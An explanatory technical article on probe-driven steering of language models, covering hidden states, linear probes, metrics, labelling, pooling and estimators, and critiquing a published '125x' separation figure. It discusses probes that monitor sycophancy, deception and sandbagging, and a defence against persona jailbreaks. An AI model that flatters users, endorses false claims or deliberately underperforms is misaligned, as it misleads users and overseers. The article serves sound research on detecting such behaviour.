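# Steering language models during generation with hidden-state probes, and validating the probes

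## How hidden states are read and changed while a model writes

Steering a language model means changing its behaviour while it generates text, without changing its weights (its trained parameters). One method uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether some behaviour is present or about to appear. When the probe's score rises too high, a program intervenes in the generation. Researchers have tried such methods on truthfulness, refusals, sycophancy (excessive agreement with or flattery of the user) and drift out of the helpful-assistant role. Most of this work uses models with public weights, because it needs access to internal activity that a chat window does not display.

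### Producing one token

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the text so far into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass that vector through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, each hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

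Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each token separately. Each part computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update is:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running sum is the residual stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe a layer as reading the current vector, computing, and adding its result to make the next one. Because layers add to a shared vector, a steering program can add a vector of its own between two layers, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

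After the last layer the model converts the final token's hidden state into logits, one raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If there were only three candidates, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next position. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and in each round the program can read the hidden states and intervene.

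The hidden state is a sensible place to look for a behaviour before it appears in the text. It gathers information from all earlier tokens through attention and carries signals about the tokens likely to come next, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Changing the hidden state can also have a lasting effect, because later tokens attend to vectors computed from the altered state.

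### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The sigmoid function turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For example, if a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the products are 2, −0.5 and 1, so s = 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p = 0.82. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states. The score rises as h moves along that direction, and b sets where the score is zero. The 0.82 is a probability only for a mix of examples like the one in the probe's training set. If the behaviour is much rarer in use than in that set, the true chance will be lower.

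More complex probes often score higher, but their scores are weaker evidence of what the model computes. A large nonlinear probe can compute a property from other information in the hidden state, even if the model never does. A linear probe is less able to do this, though it can still detect something that only correlates with the behaviour.

### Measuring how well a probe separates two classes

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 replies, 50 of which flatter the user, and flags those that score above a threshold. The table defines five common measures, and its first three examples use these replies.

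| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real cases that the probe flags | 40 of the 50 flattering replies: 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the probe flags | 95 of the 950 harmless replies: 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 135 flags: 0.30 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing | Positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and negatives at 0.5 and 0.2 form six pairs; the positive is higher in five: 0.83 |
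| d′ ("d-prime") | Distance between the two classes' mean scores, in standard deviations | Means of 3.1 and 1.0, standard deviation 1.0: 2.1 |

Recall, false positive rate and precision change with the threshold, while AUROC and d′ describe the scores as a whole. If both classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a d′ of 2.1 gives an AUROC of 0.93. On the same two curves, a threshold of about 2.3 gives roughly the recall and false positive rate in the table.

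So seven in ten of a probe's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is 0.93, because flattery is rare in this sample. With 500 flattering and 500 harmless replies, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.89, and the AUROC would not change.

### Read, decide, act

A probe becomes part of a control loop when its score can change what the model does next. In each round, a program reads a hidden state and applies a rule, called the gate, to decide whether to intervene. Software for running models in production has begun to support both reading hidden states and intervening. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in for the widely used serving engine vLLM. Its passive mode saves selected internal states without changing the generation, and its active mode alters them.

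The program can act in three places:

- **The hidden state.** The program adds a steering vector, or removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a given direction (ablation), before the remaining layers run.
- **The token probabilities.** The program raises or lowers logits just before sampling. *Logit-level* methods such as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) belong here.
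- **The text already written.** The program discards a passage and generates it again, or produces several versions and keeps the best. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used a classifier to rank finished samples in this way, and also threw out samples that repeated themselves.

Such a loop has to deal with cases like this one from Vennemeyer and colleagues. A user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. The reply contains both praise and sycophantic agreement, meaning that the model endorses a false claim although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally.

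The praise example, with invented numbers, shows one pass through the loop. The model has written "You are", and the most likely next token is "brilliant", with a logit of 2. Two blander words have logits of 1 and 0. The probe reads the hidden state of "are" at a middle layer and returns 0.82, which is above the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the program intervenes. It could subtract a multiple of the praise direction from the hidden state and let the later layers compute new logits. It could also lower the logit of "brilliant" from 2 to −1, which cuts that word's probability from 0.67 to 0.09 but does nothing to prevent "a genius" two tokens later. Or it could delete "You are" and start the sentence again. In each case, the model then produces its next token and the loop repeats.

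The experiments behind the example suggest that one probe for "sycophancy" would be too coarse. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model, Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate praise from other replies by layer 8. Sycophantic and genuine agreement became almost perfectly separable (AUROC above 0.97) only in layers 20 to 30. Steering along the praise direction changed how often the model gave praise but barely changed the rate of either kind of agreement. A loop that removed the compliment would therefore probably leave the wrong sum in place.

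These results may not carry over to a live loop. The team read hidden states at the end of a sentence, whereas the loop above has to decide in the middle of one. Their label also covered exaggerated praise whether or not the user had earned it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced, so a probe trained mainly on compliments to the person, such as "You are brilliant", may miss it.

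Anthropic has built a working loop of this kind for a different behaviour. It uses an "Assistant Axis", found in three open models, which is the direction from the average hidden state of other personas towards that of the helpful assistant. Constantly pushing hidden states towards the assistant end made the models harder to talk into harmful role-play, but risked damaging their abilities. The researchers therefore intervened only when a hidden state left its normal range along the axis. This "activation capping" roughly halved harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play to get round a model's safeguards), with no loss on capability benchmarks.

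### History

Researchers first used probes to measure hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing the network. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to steer a GPT-2 model. At every token, their program (PPLM) calculated which change to the model's stored internal state would raise the classifier's score for, say, positive sentiment. It made that change in three to ten small steps, then sampled from the recomputed probabilities. Each token required a backward pass, a computationally intensive calculation also used in training.

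Several methods published in 2023 avoided that extra computation by finding a direction in advance. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li and colleagues, 2023) used probes to find the attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) most related to truthfulness, then shifted their outputs by a fixed amount at every token. This raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which, for example, subtracts the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the difference while the model writes. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider field its name and divided it into reading representations and controlling them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*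 (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs, which reduces noise. Llama 2 endorsed a user's plan to eat only dessert at every meal when the paper's sycophancy vector was added, and recommended a balanced diet when it was subtracted.

### Why steer instead of retraining

Retraining is still the natural choice for a change that should be permanent and apply everywhere. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare the options and consider steering suited to changes that are contextual, conditional or temporary. A steered model returns to its original behaviour as soon as the program stops intervening. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples, is hard to undo and can erode unrelated skills.

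Steering also takes less compute than fine-tuning, although the saving can be modest. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one GPU to compute a steering vector. For a small model, that difference is hardly enough to decide between the methods. The need for less labelled data may matter more. Li and colleagues could find usable directions with as few as 40 samples, far fewer than training on human feedback requires. Ko and colleagues also stress that when a company takes a model out of service to retrain it, every application that depends on it is disrupted.

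An instruction in the prompt is a harder baseline for steering to beat. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting often did better than steering on AxBench, a large benchmark of steering methods. The paper's own method, which learns to move hidden states along a curved path in several steps, is the first learned method to beat prompting there consistently. A steering experiment without a prompting baseline therefore doesn't show whether a one-sentence instruction would have been enough. Steering one attribute can also change others, Ostermann and colleagues warn, because hidden states often encode several concepts in overlapping directions.

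### Two questions

Whether a probe-driven loop works depends on two questions that need separate evidence.

A probe can score well without detecting the behaviour it is meant to detect. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before the network had been trained, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. With language models, a probe can likewise rely on the length or wording of the examples instead of the behaviour.

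Acting on what a probe reads may not change the model's behaviour, because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't determine the output. In the LLaMA-7B model, Li and colleagues found a 40% gap between how accurately probes could tell true answers from false ones and how accurately the model answered. Similarly, in the sycophancy experiments, probes could detect praise by layer 8, but steering first had an effect around layer 20. The earliest layer at which a probe reads a behaviour well may therefore be a poor place to steer it.

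## Labelling examples and training the probe

A probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of examples it trains on, even if that is only their length. What it detects therefore usually depends more on the choice of labels, examples and tokens than on how it is fitted.

### The label

A label can describe what the model is doing at a given token or what it is about to do. A gate that should act before the behaviour appears in the text needs the second kind of label, a forecast, which is easy to define slightly wrongly.

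One example is CF-HoT, a system that tries to keep language models out of repetitive loops. According to its documentation page, LoganResearch's *Adaptive Repetition Controller*, the probe learns to predict whether the current token will appear again within the next 32 tokens. The accompanying preprint, *Predicting and Suppressing Repetitive Degeneration in Language Models via Hidden-State Risk Estimation* (2026), describes the same kind of label. However, a companion record, *Adaptive Repetition Suppression in Language Models via Learned Risk Prediction*, describes the label as whether the next token will repeat a recent one. If the model has just written "cat", a probe trained on the first label estimates whether "cat" will reappear within 32 tokens, while a probe trained on the second estimates whether the next word will repeat a recent word.

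The system uses the score to lower the logits of recently used tokens before sampling, and only the next-token label matches that use. The 32-token label is also positive for many commas and uses of "the" in ordinary prose, so a probe could do well by recognising common tokens. The training text makes this more likely because it comes from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with plenty of normal repetition and hardly any of the loops that the system should prevent.

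Other probes predict the outcome of a whole answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) labelled answers to 599 logic questions as correct or incorrect, then read the hidden states only 48 tokens into the reasoning. None of the 20 openings checked by eye stated an answer. Surface features of the text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing, and adding the hidden states raised this by 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365). A fine-tuned language model that read the visible text was a stronger predictor, so the probe may have captured only information that a good reader could infer from the text.

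When a whole run gets one label, a probe can also learn which tasks are hard, but the gate has to detect which attempts are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem for AI agents, which work through a task over many turns. Its probes use the hidden state after turn 1, 3, 5 or 10. The paper keeps all attempts at a task together in either the training set or the test set, and also computes AUROC within each task.

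One label per response is cheap, but it marks the greeting as sycophantic along with the flattery. For a gate that decides token by token, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, produced finer labels. They had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, pick out the names, dates and citations in long answers and mark each one as supported or not. Every token then took the label of the phrase it belonged to. Even this is too coarse in places, since in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss allows for that:

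L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the probability p moves away from the label y. The left-hand sum runs over all tokens i. The right-hand sum runs over the marked phrases s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each, so one high score is enough to classify a fabricated phrase correctly. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from individual tokens to phrases. Tokens inside a marked phrase get a weight w of 10 and all others a weight of 1, because otherwise the many easy background tokens would dominate the sum.

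Labels can come from a rule, a person or another language model. A rule such as CF-HoT's is free and always applied correctly, but it detects only what it was written to detect. People are slow, and researchers mostly use them to check a model's labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the stakes of a conversation from 1 to 10, and its own confidence. They discarded every case with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, and checked some of the remaining labels by hand. This gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the borderline cases that are hardest for a gate to classify.

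To check their judge, Obeso and colleagues compared it with a human annotator, who agreed with it on 84% of 50 phrases. They also planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages. The judge caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged phrases. At those rates, in a set of answers with 100 fabricated phrases and 400 genuine ones, the judge would flag about 81 fabricated phrases and 63 genuine ones, so 44% of the positive labels would be wrong. A probe can still find roughly the right direction if such errors are random, but its AUROC against the same labels would partly measure agreement with the judge's mistakes.

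Labels based on the model's own behaviour don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they can measure something other than what their name suggests. To find a direction for "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, had three models answer each trivia question six times and labelled a question unknown if no answer was right. The models could reply "I don't know", and questions on which they abstained made up 68% to 92% of the unknown class. As the paper points out, the resulting direction mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly, so it is a poor detector of confident mistakes.

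### Positive, negative and neutral examples

The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests from people who defend computer systems look very similar, so the training data includes "hard negatives", harmless examples that resemble attack requests. It also includes ordinary material unrelated to hacking, such as user traffic without personal details. A probe that fired on any mention of hacking would appear accurate if ordinary traffic were the only negative class. If all the negatives were hard ones, training would not constrain the probe's scores on recipes or holiday plans, and it might fire on those.

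A probe for sycophancy needs honest agreement among its negatives for the same reason. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on replies to a professor who states a belief. The positives agree with a false claim, and 29% of the negatives agree with a true one. A probe that detected only agreement would score those negatives the same as the positives and rank the other 71% below them, for an AUROC of about 0.86. The best probe scored well above that, at 0.976, on held-out examples from the training topics. On arithmetic claims, an unseen topic, it scored 0.879, which is hardly better than an agreement detector if the share of honest agreement is similar there. Bajwa and Poesio did not test sycophantic against honest agreement directly, and they note that their scores may partly measure whether a reply echoes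 the user's claim.

Matched pairs remove many such shortcuts. If two texts are identical except for the behaviour, subtracting their hidden states cancels out their shared topic, wording and length. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts and cut the last five words from each, so that "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" could end truthfully or not. They put an instruction to be honest before one copy and an instruction to be deceptive before the other. The probe uses only the hidden states from the unfinished fact, 7 of the 56 tokens in this example, because the instruction contains a word that reveals the label.

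The two examples in such a pair still differ in everything else that the instruction changes. The probe could learn to detect a deceptive persona and miss lies that the model tells without being asked. The test results are consistent with this. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on scenarios where, again, only the context differed. The best probe reached 0.706 on role-playing scenarios where the answer itself was honest or deceptive.

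Some behaviours don't allow such tight pairs. For example, a high-stakes message and a trivial one cannot have the same words. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples of both, its examples relied on a few telltale words. They then had it invent situations first and write each one up in varying tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and ignores their order, and removed examples whose labels were obvious from words such as "trivial".

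The text used for training can be scripted or written by the model itself. Feeding scripted replies through the model and recording its hidden states is quick and gives full control over the pairs, but the model might never have written those words, and a live gate is applied only to text the model generates. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had each model write its own arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Responses like these need checking, because models do not always follow instructions. An evaluator classed only 66.5% of the responses from a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) as deceptive, against 79.2% for one with 14 billion. For reasoning models, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) lets the model reason and answer freely, then labels each example by what the model did.

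For detecting factual errors, the form of the training text seems to matter more than which model wrote it. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Training on short trivia answers lowered AUROC by about 0.10 when the probe was tested on long answers, regardless of how many short answers they added. A deception probe may depend more on training with the model's own output, because it should detect the intention behind the words.

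A few examples from the intended setting can help a probe considerably. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32, half high-stakes and half not, improved a probe trained on synthetic data. This matters for rare behaviours, for which positive examples are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) draws the optimistic conclusion stated in its title.

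### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually fit a quick probe at every layer and keep the layer that scores best in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest). In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that a persona is simpler to represent than a whole situation. Boxo and colleagues found that accuracy was near chance in early layers and peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model.

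The choice of layer may not matter much beyond the early layers. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to use the layer at about 44% of each model's depth. When they later compared ten depths, the average AUROC at that layer was within 0.004 of the best in all three models.

For a control loop, an earlier layer may be better even if the probe is slightly less accurate there, because a change to the hidden state can then act through more of the remaining layers. Obeso and colleagues place their probe at 95% of the depth, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. When a probe that late detects a problem, only a few layers remain, so the program would have to change the logits or wait for the next token.

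### Choosing and averaging tokens

A response of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states at each layer, and a probe with one label per response has to reduce them to one score. This step is called pooling. The common rules are:

- **Last token:** s = w·h_n. Attention has given this state access to everything before it.
- **Mean:** s = (1/n) Σ w·h_i. For a linear probe, averaging the scores and scoring the averaged hidden state give the same result.
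- **Maximum:** s = max_i w·h_i, the score of the single most suspicious token.
- **Attention:** s = Σ a_i (v·h_i), where the weights a_i = softmax(q·h_i) come from a second learned vector q, so the probe learns where to look.

The best rule for combining tokens varies by task. For detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread across the conversation, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from attention, a related softmax weighting and the mean, and consistently poor results from the last token. The last token did best in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, because the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word. Boxo and colleagues also found it better than averaging, and Sadeghi and Becker found it better than the maximum. Even within one project on company reporting, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token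 was best for environmental content and the maximum was best for social and governance content.

Choosing between the mean and the maximum token score is harder when texts vary in length. Suppose a text contains 20 incriminating tokens that each score 3, and its other tokens are harmless and each score −1. The mean is +1 if the text has 40 tokens, but −0.96 if it has 2,000, because the harmless tokens dilute the score, and the probe misses the incriminating ones. The maximum is 3 in both cases, but it produces more false alarms as texts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a false alarm, an entirely harmless text would cause at least one 4% of the time at 40 tokens and 86% of the time at 2,000. Kramár and colleagues encountered dilution when they moved from short prompts to long ones. One of their remedies averages the scores within sliding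 windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so that neither one odd token nor a long harmless passage determines the result.

A September 2026 experiment shows how strongly a result can depend on pooling. A researcher trained probes for deception on 287 role-playing dialogues and tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some of which were sandbagging (deliberately worse than the model could do). One probe averaged hidden states over the full response, and a separately trained one averaged only the last four tokens. The researcher then replaced every answer with the same sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the original choice, and kept the original labels. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the AUROCs were:

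| Tokens averaged | Original answers | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit helped one probe and hurt the other, a difference of 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Testing only one pooling rule would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion about the effect of format. The experiment doesn't show which rule is better. Three of the four AUROC values are below 0.5, so the probes tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The fixed sentence also replaced the reasoning that each answer's label was based on, so the edit changed more than the format. In an exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B, the same replacement hardly changed the full-response AUROC.

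In live use, a gate has another problem: the end of the response doesn't exist yet. It can only pool over the tokens so far. One solution that Kramár and colleagues tested is an exponential moving average of the token scores:

EMA_j = α s_j + (1 − α) EMA_{j−1}

With α = 0.5, the current token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, so the average mostly reflects the last few tokens. But the probe was trained on averages over full texts, so a threshold chosen on full responses may not suit this much shorter-range average.

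### Fitting the probe

Once each example is a single labelled vector, several methods can find the direction w. In the table, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean hidden states of the positive and negative examples. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how widely examples of the same class spread along each axis and how their coordinates vary together.

| Estimator | What it computes | What it assumes | What it costs |
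|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | w = μ₁ − μ₀ | Examples of a class spread equally in every direction | Two averages, nothing to tune |
| Whitened difference | w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | Both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, and the estimate of Σ is accurate | A covariance matrix with millions of entries |
| Regularised logistic regression | The w and b with the smallest prediction error plus a penalty λ‖w‖² | A flat boundary separates the classes | An iterative fit and a choice of λ |
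| PCA first | Any of the above, using only the k directions in which the examples vary most | The behaviour shows up in those directions | A choice of k, and possibly the signal |
| Small network over several layers | A curved function of many hidden states | There are enough varied examples to fit it | Up to millions of weights, and results that vary between training runs |

A two-dimensional example shows why the choice matters. Let the class means differ by μ₁ − μ₀ = (1, 1). Within each class, let the first axis have a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 10, without correlation, so that Σ = diag(0.1, 10). For any direction w, the separation is:

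d′ = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

The denominator in each ratio below is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The difference of means uses w = (1, 1), which gives 2/√(0.1 + 10) = 2/3.18 ≈ 0.63. Whitening divides each component of the difference by that component's variance, which gives w = (10, 0.1) and a ratio of 10.1/√(10² × 0.1 + 0.1² × 10) = 10.1/3.18 ≈ 3.18. If the scores are normally distributed, these ratios correspond to AUROCs of about 0.67 and 0.99.

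The noisy second axis causes the whole gap. The class means are equally far apart along both axes, but the examples scatter ten times as widely along the second. The difference of means gives both axes equal weight, so 99% of the variance in its scores comes from the second. Whitening gives the first axis 100 times the weight of the second. A probe that ignored the second axis would do almost as well as the whitened one, with a d′ of 3.16.

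Real hidden states are harder to whiten. A state with 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and researchers often have only a few thousand examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant λ to every variance:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A very large λ gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means, and a smaller one whitens more. Setting λ to τ, the average variance per dimension, worked well for reading. With λ near τ, probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 5.05, and setting λ to τ gives a d′ of only 1.19. The covariance in that example is known exactly, so adding a constant only makes the probe worse. When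 thousands of variances are estimated from a small sample, some come out too low by chance, and the constant keeps the probe from giving those directions too much weight.

Logistic regression reaches a similar direction without estimating Σ. If both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance, it converges to the whitened direction as the data grows. With few examples it needs the penalty, because a linear probe can separate even random labels when there are more dimensions than examples. Bajwa and Poesio first rescale each number in the hidden state to unit variance, which is common and does part of the whitening. The axes in the example above are uncorrelated, so dividing each one by its within-class standard deviation would also bring the difference of means up to 3.18. In real hidden states the axes are correlated, and rescaling does not remove the correlations.

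The choice of estimator can matter less than the choice of tokens. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes, tested on real conversations they had not been trained on, scored 0.774 with logistic regression and 0.737 with the difference of means when they used every token. When they used only the last token, the scores were 0.687 and 0.686. The difference of means is also useful for steering, because a direction that detects a behaviour well may steer it badly.

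Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the examples vary most and drops the rest, which leaves far fewer weights to fit. However, the largest variation may be unrelated to the behaviour. Reducing the two-dimensional example to one component would keep a direction almost exactly along the noisy axis, and d′ would fall to 0.32.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained only on role-playing deception scored 0.61 to 0.87 on three other kinds of deception. Probes trained on the new data within the top 100 components scored 0.87 to 0.95, which showed that those components kept enough information to detect the other kinds. A search that used labels from the new data found 8 to 15 components on which a role-playing probe did nearly as well as the probes trained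 on the new data. Taking the same number of components in order of variance worked only on the easiest of the three tests.

Someone building a probe would not have those labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component and guess which would carry over. The 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap on one hard test and 25% on the other. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one layer of one model and one training set.

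*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* includes another way to narrow the input. A network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero, and the probe is trained only on the features whose average differs most between the two classes.

### Larger probes

A probe can also combine layers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) presents probes that pool first over the tokens at each layer and then over the layers, using either a fixed rule or learned weights. CF-HoT has a similar design for single tokens. It compresses the 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers to 16, takes a learned weighted average over the layers and passes the result through a small network. LoganResearch gives its size as about 50,000 parameters, but the compression step alone has 32 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 2.1 million, which matches the 8.4-megabyte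 file at four bytes per parameter. Training two million weights takes much more data than training the 4,096 of a linear probe at one layer. A probe that reads all 32 layers also produces its output only after the last one has run, which is too late to change the current token's hidden state, so CF-HoT acts on the logits.

Nonlinear probes also vary more from one training run to the next. Kramár and colleagues found large differences between probes trained from different random starting points, so they trained many and kept the ones that did best on separate validation data.

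The bigger problem is that a flexible probe can learn to do the task itself, which makes its results hard to interpret. Suppose a model's hidden state records whether the user's claim is true and whether the reply agrees with it, each as +1 or −1. We want to know whether the model also represents "this reply is correct". A reply is correct when the two numbers match, at (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and incorrect at (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. A small network used as the probe can classify every case correctly by multiplying the two numbers, even if the model itself never combines them.

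The failure of a linear probe can also be misleading, because better labels may remove the apparent need for a more complex probe. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first labelled each square black, white or empty, and needed nonlinear probes to recover the board. Linear probes worked once the labels were "mine", "the opponent's" and "empty", which evidently came closer to how the model kept track of the game.

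This is a serious problem for steering. In the example with two facts, the hidden state has no "correctness" direction to push along, however well the network detects correct replies. It matters less for a monitor that only raises alarms, which can do its own computing provided that it still works on new data. Kramár and colleagues use nonlinear probes for this kind of monitoring.

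## Why a large separation ratio proves little

Developers often summarize a probe with one number for how far apart it puts the two classes. For CF-HoT, the repetition controller described above, the number is 125×. Logan Napolitano publishes the system under the name LoganResearch, and *CF-HoT*, a preprint record for the project, presents the figure as the "core validated result". It is the approximate ratio of two mean risk scores on LoganResearch's page, 0.998 for tokens that will repeat and 0.008 for tokens that won't.

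### Four formulas for one word

Researchers use "separation" for several quantities. In the table, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores of the positive and negative examples, and σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations. The last column assumes that σ₁ and σ₀ are equal.

| Quantity | Formula | What a value of 125 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | μ₁ / μ₀ | No particular d′, because the formula ignores spread |
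| Fisher's ratio | (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (σ₁² + σ₀²) | d′ of about 16 |
| "Class separation ratio" | \|μ₁ − μ₀\| / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) | d′ of about 177 |
| d′ | (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ | d′ of 125 |

For normally distributed scores, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2). AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and the difference between their scores has mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀². The formula therefore also holds for classes with unequal spread if the σ² used in d′ is the average of the two variances. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses this version.

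A d′ of 4 already gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the separation ratio of 125 were a Fisher ratio, the probe would misorder fewer than one pair in 10²⁸, too few to measure.

Napolitano reports the same 125× under three of these formulas. LoganResearch's page for the controller divides the means, *ARC-8B* (Napolitano, 2026) defines a class separation ratio, and LoganResearch's *CF-HoT Weights*, a later page that collects 19 probes, defines separation as Fisher's ratio. Three different formulas would hardly ever give the same value from the same scores. Dividing the published means does give 125, so the number is almost certainly a ratio of means.

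Other figures in *ARC-8B* support this. At a threshold of 0.70, the repetition probe has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91. If the two classes were equally common and their scores bell-shaped, those values would correspond to a d′ of about 2.9 and a class separation ratio of about 2.1. With equally common classes, other score distributions could give a somewhat higher ratio, but Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, rules out any ratio above about 5. A ratio of 125 would be possible only if at most about one in 900 examples were positive.

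The recall also conflicts with the mean score of 0.998. If 9% of the repeating tokens score below 0.70 and no score can exceed 1, the mean for all repeating tokens is at most 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.70 = 0.973. The two sets of figures must come from different probes or different data.

For the other behaviours, the numbers changed greatly between the two pages. F1, in the third column, combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

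| Behaviour | Separation in *ARC-8B* | F1 in *ARC-8B* | Separation in *CF-HoT Weights* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 125× | 0.92 | 125× |
| Verbosity | 2.1× | 0.70 | 272× |
| Hedging | 1.5× | 0.64 | 168× |
| Sycophancy | 1.2× | 0.56 | 230× |

Some of the increase may be real. Napolitano evidently trained new probes for these three behaviours, because the later ones read layers 10, 20 and 30 of the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas those in *ARC-8B* combine all 32 layers of a related fine-tuned model. But *CF-HoT Weights* gives no precision, recall or AUROC for the new probes, so a reader can't tell whether the sycophancy probe improved from poor to excellent or only the way of calculating separation changed. The earlier probe was certainly poor, since flagging every example would have given an F1 of 0.67 if half of them were positive.

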